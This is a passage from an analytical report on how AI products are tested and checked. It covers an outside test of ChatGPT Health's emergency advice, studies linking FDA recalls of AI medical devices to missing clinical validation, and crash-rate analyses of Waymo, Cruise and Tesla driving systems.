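The 50% figure is also uncertain because the researchers tested many variations of only two emergency scenarios. A tool that always got one scenario right and the other wrong would score 50%, however many variations they tried. Different scenarios could have produced a much lower or higher figure.

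The evidence is stronger for the narrower finding that the tool repeatedly told a patient with a dangerous asthma attack that they could wait. That fault is worth fixing however often the tool makes such errors overall. To estimate the overall rate, testers would need dozens of different emergencies, preferably from real patients whose outcomes are known.

Such a test would be easier to arrange than a test of a hospital product, because the public can use ChatGPT Health without a vendor's permission. But OpenAI can update the model at any time, so a team that repeated the test a few months later and got a better result might have tested a different model. The team would need access to the old version to tell whether the original finding was wrong or OpenAI had fixed the fault.

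## Whether testing before approval predicts fewer recalls

An outside test can show that a product is less accurate than its developer reported, but it can't show whether more testing before sale would have prevented harm to patients. Researchers have studied that question using the recalls that the FDA publishes. In a recall, a company may take the product out of use, or it may only need to correct a fault or reword a warning. The FDA grades recalls from class I, for the most dangerous faults, to class III.

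### Two studies of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) both started from the FDA's public list of AI devices. Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require a trial on patients.

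| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Devices compared with those that reported a clinical study | No clinical validation reported | No information on whether there was a study |
| Result | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high | Hazard of recall 1.39 times as high |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

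The raw counts behind Ren's study help explain these figures. They come from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), for which Windecker, Baj and colleagues read the FDA's summary for each device.

| What the summary says about a clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| There was one | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| There was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
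| Nothing either way | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The odds of recall are the number of devices recalled divided by the number not recalled. They are 17/201, or 0.085, for devices with no study and 13/492, or 0.026, for devices with a study. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.2. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

A hazard ratio also accounts for time. It compares the rates at which companies recall devices that are still on the market without a recall, so a device cleared last month does not count as a success just because it has not been recalled yet.

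Lee's 95% interval is a confidence interval. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true ratio. Ren's is a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio if the model and its starting assumptions are right. Lee's interval lies entirely above 1. Ren's includes 1, so it is compatible with no effect, or with slightly fewer recalls among devices whose summaries lack the information.

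### Why the estimates differ

The two studies' raw data differ much less than their results. The odds ratio is about 3.1 if Ren's devices with no study are grouped with those whose summaries don't mention one, roughly as Lee classified them. So most of the difference in results probably comes from the statistical models.

Lee modeled whether a company had ever recalled a device, and accounted for time only by separating devices cleared from 2020 to 2024 from older ones. A device cleared in January 2020 had almost five years in which to be recalled, while one cleared in October 2024 had a few weeks. If newer summaries report studies more often, part of any lower recall rate that Lee's model links to studies would be due to those devices having had less time to be recalled.

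Lee's model also did not adjust for hardware. In Ren's data, companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment, such as a scanner, but only 2.1% of those that are software alone. A study of diagnostic accuracy would not usually find a hardware fault, such as a faulty lock on a scanner. If equipment makers report fewer clinical studies, some of Lee's figure of 2.8 reflects the risks of hardware. However, 109 of Lee's 182 recalls involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which a clinical study is more likely to catch.

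Ren's model adjusted for hardware and time on the market, but it may have corrected too much by also adjusting for problems reported after sale. Suppose a company skips a clinical study, its software misreads scans, hospitals complain and the company recalls the software. A model that compares only devices with similar complaints will attribute part of that recall to the complaints, even though the missing study led to them. Ren's model also pulled weak effects towards zero, which is sensible with more than 30 possible factors and only 43 recalled devices. For these reasons Ren's estimate may be too low, while Lee's is probably too high.

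Differences in counting matter more for the other headline figures. Lee found 17 more recalled devices than Ren. Lee's list had only 47 more devices and ran about three months later, which can hardly explain that gap, so the teams probably matched recalls to devices differently. Lee also counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as a separate event, so one recall covering five devices counted as five events.

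On that count, 43.4% of recall events came within a year of clearance. That share is partly due to the devices' age, since many were new and a new device can only have an early recall. But Lee's survival estimates, which allow for time on the market, still imply a higher recall rate in the first year (3.4% of devices) than over the next two (about 1.6% a year).

### How much Ren's result supports

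In their abstract, Ren and colleagues report "an increased likelihood of recall" for devices with missing information, without giving the interval. They counted a factor as raising the risk if their model gave at least an 80% probability that its hazard ratio was above 1, so a factor could qualify with a one-in-five chance that it doesn't raise the risk. With so many factors in the model, a few would probably qualify by luck.

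They also call missing information one of the most significant factors, although it had the smallest hazard ratio of the factors they flagged as raising the risk. Combining software with hardware, for example, had a ratio of 4.45. Devices whose summaries stated that there had been no study did not meet the 80% rule, which is odd if the lack of a study causes recalls.

The model's predictions also overlap heavily. For a typical radiology product with hardware and no reported problems, the predicted chance of a recall in the first year was 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% when the summary lacked this information. The interval for the 3.7% figure runs from about 1% to 13%. Ren's study is therefore weak evidence that clinical studies prevent recalls, though it does not contradict Lee's.

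Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026), in *PROACTIVE-AI*, trained a model that predicted recalls with an AUC of 0.96 and relied heavily on the number of patients in clinical trials. The recalled devices came from Lee's data, so this result doesn't independently confirm Lee's. The records of recalled and other devices also came in different formats, and a language model filled in missing details, mostly for the recalled ones. The recall model may therefore have partly learned which file a device came from.

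### Missing paperwork and missing tests

A public summary is much shorter than the file a company sends to the FDA, so it may leave out a careful study. A study that it does mention may also be poor. Windecker and colleagues could not find the study design for 259 of the 505 devices with a reported study.

Sparse summaries may also reflect other differences between products or their makers. In Ren's data, companies recalled 6.7% of devices whose summaries did not mention DICOM, the standard format for medical images, compared with 3.6% of those that followed it. Mentioning a file format is unlikely to prevent recalls, but devices whose summaries omit it may be older, more likely to include hardware, or not imaging products. The same could be true of devices without a reported study.

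In Windecker's table, companies recalled four of the 53 devices with a prospective or randomised study, but only one of the 193 with a retrospective study, which uses past patients' data. If better testing prevented recalls, we would expect the opposite. But these recall counts are very small, and companies may run stronger trials on riskier products. That possibility is also a reason to distrust the simpler comparison between devices with and without a study.

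Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers on Lee's study, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The study can't establish that, because it found only an association between recalls and missing validation. It recommends either prospective testing or clearances that lapse if there is no confirming data.

Neither study recorded who ran the tests. Developers usually run or pay for the studies in these files, so even a perfect link between clinical studies and fewer recalls would support more testing, but not independent testing in particular. Ren found a hazard ratio of 1.67 for devices that were not eligible for third-party review. This does not mean outside reviewers prevent recalls, because the variable is whether an accredited firm was allowed to review the file, not whether one did. In the raw data, the ineligible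 devices had fewer recalls than the eligible ones, 4.1% against 5.5%.

### What a recall measures

Before a company recalls a product, somebody has to notice a fault, report it and persuade the company to act. When a product is widely used, more people have a chance to notice. Suppose two programs have the same fault, and each hospital that uses one has a 1% chance of discovering it in a given year. With 10 hospitals, the chance that at least one discovers it is about 10% (1 − 0.99^10). With 500 hospitals, it is above 99%. The more popular program is therefore much more likely to be recalled, even though the two are equally safe for each patient.

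This may explain much of Lee's most striking result, that companies listed on a stock exchange made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But listed companies are often large, with many customers and staff who handle complaints. They also accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units, which suggests their products were much more widely used. Neither AI study adjusted for how often people used each device, so there is no way to tell which explanation matters more.

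Serious harm can also occur without a recall. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) give the example of Essure, a sterilisation implant that its manufacturer withdrew after major safety concerns but never formally recalled. A recall's class is also an imperfect guide to harm. They judge that a class II recall of a metal hip implant had a much larger effect on public health than a class I recall of a surgical stapler.

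Recall counts can also miss faults in AI software, because a company can fix a fault in an update without calling it a recall. Lee and colleagues could not count such updates. Many other faults are never reported. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* found that doctors in several specialties regarded reporting device problems as futile, impossible or unnecessary. A low recall rate can therefore mean that a product is safe, that it is unused or that nobody has reported its faults.

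### Stricter and looser routes for other devices

Medical devices in general offer much more data, and two large comparisons of stricter and looser entry point in opposite directions.

| Study | Looser entry | Stricter entry | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Approved first in Europe: 27% had a safety alert or recall | Approved first in the US: 14% | 2.9 times as high with looser entry (1.4 to 6.2) |
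| Dubin and colleagues | 510(k) clearance: 10.7% recalled | Premarket approval: 27.1% recalled | 2.74 times as high with stricter entry (2.19 to 3.44) |

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. Europe generally approved devices sooner than the United States did. The median gap was about three years for devices that needed a full new premarket approval in the United States, but only a month for those that took the 510(k) route, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*.

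The result fits the idea that more demanding review keeps out dangerous products, but it could also reflect companies' choices about where to launch. A company with strong trial results might go to the FDA early, while one with a less certain product might try Europe first. The group approved first in Europe also includes 103 devices that never got American approval. Some companies may have dropped their American plans because the device ran into trouble in Europe, in which case the device was in that group because of the trouble. Hwang's model included a separate term for devices approved only in Europe, which should remove some of this bias but not the effect of companies choosing where to launch.

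Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 devices that entered the American market from 2008 to 2017. The hazard of a class I recall was 7.3 times as high after premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence, as after 510(k) clearance. The obvious explanation is that the FDA reserves premarket approval for high-risk products such as pacemakers. A fault in a pacemaker is more likely to kill than a fault in a powered wheelchair. The FDA also requires follow-up studies more often for these high-risk products, which can uncover faults that would otherwise go unnoticed.

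The way the FDA records recalls adds to the difference. A manufacturer can modify an approved high-risk device many times, and the FDA lists any resulting recall under the original approval. A significant change to a 510(k) device needs a new clearance, and the changed version counts as a separate device. One premarket approval can therefore accumulate recalls from several versions of a product.

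Comparing devices within one route removes some of this selection. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports on research by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues into 193 treatment devices with premarket approval. About 35% had a serious recall, and most features of the device and its evidence did not predict which ones, but the design of the main trial was an exception. Class I recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose trial had no control group, 12.4% of those whose trial used earlier patients or other non-concurrent controls, and 6.3% of those whose trial had a control group treated at the same time.

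This is better evidence for rigorous testing than anything in the AI studies, though the researchers examined many features and one could stand out by chance. Even a good trial can miss faults that emerge after it ends. In their data, the median trial followed patients for six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval.

A reviewer can sometimes find a warning sign without running any test. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) examined 35,176 devices cleared by the 510(k) route, of which companies recalled 11.4%. The chance of recall was about 9 percentage points higher for devices whose applications cited earlier devices with three or more ongoing recalls. Fewer than 1% of applications cited such devices, so asking those companies for more evidence would add little work.

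### When the FDA loosens its rules

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, came closer to measuring cause and effect by studying types of device that the FDA had moved to a lower risk class. Rogers compared each type before and after the change, then subtracted the change over the same years in similar types that the FDA had left alone:

effect = change in reclassified types − change in comparison types

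If serious incidents fell by five a year in the reclassified types and by two in the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of three a year. Riskier devices can have more incidents throughout without distorting this estimate, as long as both groups would have followed the same trend without the reclassification.

When the FDA moved devices from class III to class II, which usually replaced premarket approval with the 510(k) route, reports of serious harm did not change consistently, although the preferred estimate suggested more hospitalisations. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* calls the results somewhat noisy. When the FDA moved devices from class II to class I, which generally ended review before sale, reported hospitalisations fell by 61–71%.

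Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to lawsuits. Manufacturers could no longer defend themselves in court by pointing to FDA clearance, so they had more reason to make their products safe. Safety improved less at small firms, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy. A later round of deregulation in 2015 covered devices that already lacked this legal protection, and it brought no detectable change in safety.

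This is the best evidence here for relying on developers and acting on problems later, but it applies poorly to new medical AI, where lawsuits are a weaker threat. The FDA also chose to loosen the rules for types of device whose risks it thought it understood, and many were simple products such as ventilator tubing. Rogers found that safety tended to get worse when the type of device was younger than about 30 years for a move from class III to II, or 63 years for a move from II to I.

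### How to isolate the effect of independence

None of these studies compares similar products that differ only in who tested them. A randomised trial could, if the FDA had the legal power to assign testers:

1. The FDA selects several similar types of radiology software and randomly assigns each new product to one of three groups. In the developer group, the company runs a test that the FDA has specified. In the shared-protocol group, an outside laboratory runs that same test. In the free-choice group, the laboratory also designs the test.
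2. The FDA applies the same pass mark in every group. It records delays and rejections, since a stricter tester might prevent harm but also keep useful products from patients.
3. After clearance, auditors check random samples of real cases from hospitals that use each product. They use the same reference standard throughout and don't know which group a product belongs to.
4. The researchers compare error rates and report what happened to every product assigned at the start, including those that never reached hospitals. Leaving those out would bring back the selection problem.

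Comparing the developer and shared-protocol groups would show the effect of who runs a test, and comparing the shared-protocol and free-choice groups would show whether outsiders also need to choose the test themselves.

Recalls would be a poor main outcome for such a trial. If 6% of products in one group were recalled and independent testing halved that rate, researchers would need about 745 products per group, or 1,490 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

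A study that measured audited errors instead of recalls would need far fewer products. If the products' sensitivity in hospitals varies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, about 63 products per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 4 points between groups. All three groups would require about 190 products, fewer than the number of radiology AI devices the FDA cleared in 2025 alone.

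A cheaper study could test each product twice before clearance. Researchers would randomly divide one set of patients between the developer and an outside laboratory, and both would use the same reference standard and alarm threshold. If the developers' figures were higher on average across many products, differences in the patients or in how the outcome was defined could not explain the gap. The study could finish within months, but it would not show whether independent testing leads to fewer injuries.

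## How driving systems are tested and what outsiders found

Companies test driving systems in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. Road testing is the most realistic, but fatal crashes are so rare that a company cannot drive far enough before release to measure how often its system will kill people.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car has driven n miles and nobody has died. If its true death rate is λ per mile, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−λn). Once that chance falls to 5%, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ. Solving for n gives

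n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The car therefore has to cover, without a death, the distance over which about three people would die with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated this distance as 275 million miles, using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

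Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could complete the equivalent injury test in two months. But a good car could easily fail it. Even if a car's injury rate were 82% below the human rate, it would have about a 42% chance of being in a crash that injured somebody during those 3.9 million miles. A more forgiving test, which allows for some injuries or deaths, needs many more miles:

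| What the test has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no death or injury occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row is for a car that really is 20% safer and a test with an 80% chance of detecting this. If the car were only 5% safer, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

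The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk. That assumption fails after a software update, because the new version may be better or worse than the one that drove the earlier miles. It also fails when the roads change, so a clean record on dry streets in Phoenix is poor evidence of how safely the system would drive on a snowy motorway.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that neither developers nor outside testers could simply "drive their way to safety". To demonstrate a low death rate, an outside laboratory would have to drive as many miles as the developer, probably with fewer cars. A law could therefore require independent laboratories to look for faults in chosen situations before a system is used, but not to demonstrate a low death rate by road driving.

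The American traffic death rate has hardly changed since 2013. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and its *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The corresponding test distances are about 272 million and 294 million miles, so the test gets longer as human drivers get safer.

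### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven about that far: by its own count, 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat through June 2026. But its cars have been in fatal crashes, so it cannot use the version of the test that assumes no deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. The Waymo did not cause that crash, but the human death rate also includes crashes that drivers did nothing to cause.

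At the 2025 death rate, the distance required rises to about 431 million miles with one death and about 572 million with two. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. These are Waymo's own figures for crashes in which anybody was hurt, per million miles:

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
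| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Over the whole distance, this comes to about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 predicted from the benchmark. The company reports about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 predicted.

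Waymo's rate varies fairly little between cities, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The size of the reduction in each city therefore depends heavily on how Waymo calculates the benchmark.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers work in five steps:

1. They take crashes that police recorded in the counties where Waymo operates, and official estimates of the miles people drove there. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
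2. They count the vehicles in crashes, which average 1.8 per crash. If two human drivers collide, each of them has had a crash. Counting it once would make people look almost twice as safe compared with Waymo, whose cars usually collide with somebody else's.
3. They raise the human injury figures, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. This means dividing the recorded rate by 0.68.
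4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Crowded districts tend to have more crashes per mile, so a citywide average could make Waymo look worse than it is.
5. They compare the result with the crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA, no matter who was at fault.

All five steps are reasonable, but Waymo chose them, and some make a large difference. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit every city.

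Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and the researchers did not adjust the human figures for this comparison. A crash that sets off an airbag is hard to overlook, so the correction for unreported injuries is unlikely to have created most of the apparent benefit.

The benchmark describes average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for judging whether replacing a city's current drivers with Waymos would reduce injuries, but it is too easy for judging whether the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person, which is roughly the standard in Britain's new law.

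### Who has checked the figures

The most thorough outside analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a human driver.

They dealt with unreported crashes in the opposite way from Waymo, leaving the human figures unchanged and removing minor incidents from the robotaxis' record. They read the description of each incident and, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted doubtful cases as crashes. This left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars.

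On this measure, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure of 82%, even though the study used different methods and covered a much shorter distance.

Teoh and colleagues still had to use Waymo's own crash reports and mileage. Their work was independent review, since nobody outside the company tested the cars. Small errors in the company's data would not change the conclusion, because Waymo's mileage would have to be more than five times too high to cancel an 82% reduction. Even this kind of review is harder for Waymo's rivals, which publish little or no mileage themselves. California requires mileage reports from companies that test or run driverless cars there, but no national rule does. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi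 company, but calculated crash rates only for Waymo, because it publishes its mileage.

The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes, and 35% fewer crashes when they included those without injuries. They used a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the weight Waymo gives to the busiest districts, though the two analyses also cover different years.

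Waymo's cars do better than human drivers in both San Francisco comparisons, but neither figure is clearly right. Teoh and colleagues included the suburbs, where people probably crash less often than on the downtown streets where Waymo does much of its driving, so their comparison may be unfair to the company. Waymo's weighting corrects for this, but the result then depends on a model of how risk varies from street to street.

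Some results in the IIHS study are based on so few crashes that they are too uncertain to be useful. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three. Waymo now reports 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists, based on over five times the mileage.

The IIHS data also show how much the RAND formula's result depends on the benchmark. On ordinary streets in these cities, human drivers were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle separately. With this benchmark, a company would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, half the distance that the national death rate implies.

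Insurance claims offer another check, since people can file them without a police report and a company cannot stop an injured stranger from doing so. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo over 25 million miles with claims against human drivers. According to Waymo, it found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The result is valuable but less independent than the IIHS study, because Swiss Re worked on the research with Waymo.

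### What the crash rates leave out

Few outsiders dispute that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they have driven, but outsiders disagree about how far that result extends. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale."

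Empty cars also explain part of the reduction in injuries. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Having no driver or passenger to hurt benefits public health but does not show better driving. Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction in injuries, because the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

Waymo does least well in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, while the benchmark predicts 169. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars were 91% less likely than human drivers to hit the vehicle in front, but only 40% less likely to be hit from behind, and the 40% difference could be due to chance. Other drivers may follow too closely, or Waymo's cars may brake unexpectedly. Crash totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but an outside tester could find out by driving behind the cars and recording when they brake.

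The totals also combine every version of the software. If a Waymo update doubled the rate of injury crashes and nobody noticed for 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to a total of 182. Waymo argues correctly that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, but combining the versions makes the 82% figure weak evidence about the newest one.

Some dangerous behaviour never enters the figures because it does not cause a collision. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today notes that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo had only limited mileage and its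 biggest problems of 2026 occurred.

### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in the Phoenix area once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven more cars drove between lane closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles, its second recall in just over a month (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026).

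The problem recurred in November, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that it had already imposed restrictions after the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them.

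Two more recalls followed within days, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that do not stay stopped when a police officer signals by hand. Both apply to all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault, but it was still working on a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

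Testing before use could probably have caught the construction-zone fault, since roadworks are a normal part of freeway driving and a tester can set up cones and signs on a closed road. But a short test might have missed it if the cars rarely made the mistake.

The case for an outside test was much stronger after the first incidents, because by June everyone involved knew where the cars had gone wrong and what the signs and cones had looked like. An outside laboratory could have recreated those closures, varied the lighting and the spacing of the cones, and checked the repaired software before the cars returned to the freeway. This would have taken far less work than a general test of driving ability. California now requires Waymo to show that its latest fix works, but the state could still accept the company's own tests as proof.

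Hand signals are also easy to stage, and human testers have a particular advantage with them because police officers wave in different ways, step in front of cars and change their minds. A few real officers on a closed road would quickly produce gestures that a company's engineers might leave out of a standard set.

Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, but Waymo's cars drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. Austin's school district caught them on cameras on its buses. Waymo finished installing a software fix on November 17, 2025, and issued a recall the following month. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened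 a recall query*.

The fix may still have helped, because Waymo was driving many more miles by then and people had started to watch for violations. But testing before use should have caught the original fault. Stopping for a school bus is a basic traffic rule, and a learner who broke it would fail a driving test. Testing for it takes only a bus and a closed road.

### Cruise's incomplete account

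On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not recognise that she was under the car.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company played a video of the crash to several agencies, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the part up to the first stop. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had expected the video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud, even though poor internet connections had interrupted the playback in some meetings.

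California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000 to settle a criminal case. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

A test before use could have caught the software fault, but only if the tester had thought to push a dummy under the front of the car and check whether the car stayed still. A tester from outside the engineering team might help by thinking of such situations. A paramedic or firefighter knows that people end up under vehicles, and that moving the vehicle can make their injuries much worse.

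Regulators needed direct access to the full video and the car's data, so that they did not have to rely on Cruise to point out the worst part. Testing would not have prevented the company's incomplete report, and good average figures would not have helped either. Earlier in 2023, Cruise had published an analysis in which its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers.

### Tesla's Autopilot figures

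Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over. For years the company published quarterly figures showing that its cars travelled much further between crashes with Autopilot on than with it off. Noah Goodall, a researcher at Virginia's state transportation research council, examined whether the comparison was fair.

Drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose all cars have one crash per million miles on freeways and three on other roads, and Autopilot makes no difference:

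| | Share of miles on freeways | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on | 90% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Autopilot off | 40% | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 |

Autopilot appears to reduce crashes by 45% when it has no effect at all.

In Tesla's figures, the crash rate was about 43% lower with Autopilot on. When Goodall adjusted for the type of road, the difference fell to about 10%. Separately, he estimated that adjusting for drivers' ages would raise the reported crash rates by 11%. Tesla had not published the mix of roads and drivers, so he estimated it from other studies, which makes the size of these corrections uncertain. But most of Autopilot's apparent advantage came from the roads on which people used it, so Tesla's figures are weak evidence that it prevents crashes.

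The problem lay in the comparison, so testing the cars before sale would not have fixed it. If Tesla had to publish its mileage by type of road, outsiders could make the comparison properly without running any tests. Waymo, by contrast, publishes its mileage by location and lets anyone download the data behind its results.

In 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation after Teslas using Autopilot or a related cruise control system hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Many of the crashes happened at night, despite flashing lights or cones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars for a software update that gave drivers stronger warnings to pay attention. Four months later, NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate, citing crashes of updated cars and its own early tests of them.

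Before any of these crashes, a tester could have tested a system with a fire engine parked across a lane on a closed road. Predicting how inattentive drivers become after months of uneventful trips would have been harder. Testers would need ordinary owners and plenty of time, so surveillance after sale may be a better way to study this.

In Europe, by contrast, Tesla needed an authority's approval before it could offer its more advanced supervised system, which also drives on city streets. It applied to the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. In November 2025 Tesla announced that the RDW had committed to approving the system the following February. The RDW publicly corrected this, saying that February was only when it expected Tesla to be able to show that the system met the requirements. A company has reason to heed such a correction while it still needs the authority's approval. American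 regulators have no equivalent power to withhold approval of driver assistance in ordinary cars.

### Outside tests of driver assistance

Outsiders can test driver assistance more easily than robotaxis, because anyone can buy the car. In 2024 IIHS rated 14 driver assistance systems on how well they keep the driver involved. It tested whether each system detected when drivers looked away or took their hands off the wheel, how quickly its warnings became more urgent, and what the car did if the driver still didn't respond. It rated none of the systems good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

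The outside test measured design choices that the manufacturers already knew about, such as how many seconds a driver can look away before an alarm sounds. Their own engineers could have run the same tests before sale, and some probably did. The outside test added a standard that the companies had not chosen and ratings that buyers could compare. No federal standard covered these features, so a company could do badly on the test without breaking any rule.

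In July 2025, the car website Dongchedi and the state broadcaster CCTV ran a larger track test in China. They put 36 cars through six dangerous situations on a closed stretch of highway, including a construction site at night. No car avoided a crash in all six. Two Teslas did best, each avoiding a crash in five. Manufacturers had used driver assistance to market many of the other cars, so the results attracted a lot of attention and some complaints about the method.

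The complaints had some basis, because each car appears to have faced each situation only once, and small differences in another vehicle's speed or the timing of a lane change could decide whether the car crashed. A single failure still shows that the car cannot handle that situation reliably, and its engineers can investigate it. A single pass is much weaker evidence, because a car that crashes 19 times out of 20 still has a 5% chance of passing. The ranking of the cars is therefore less trustworthy than the finding that all of them could fail.

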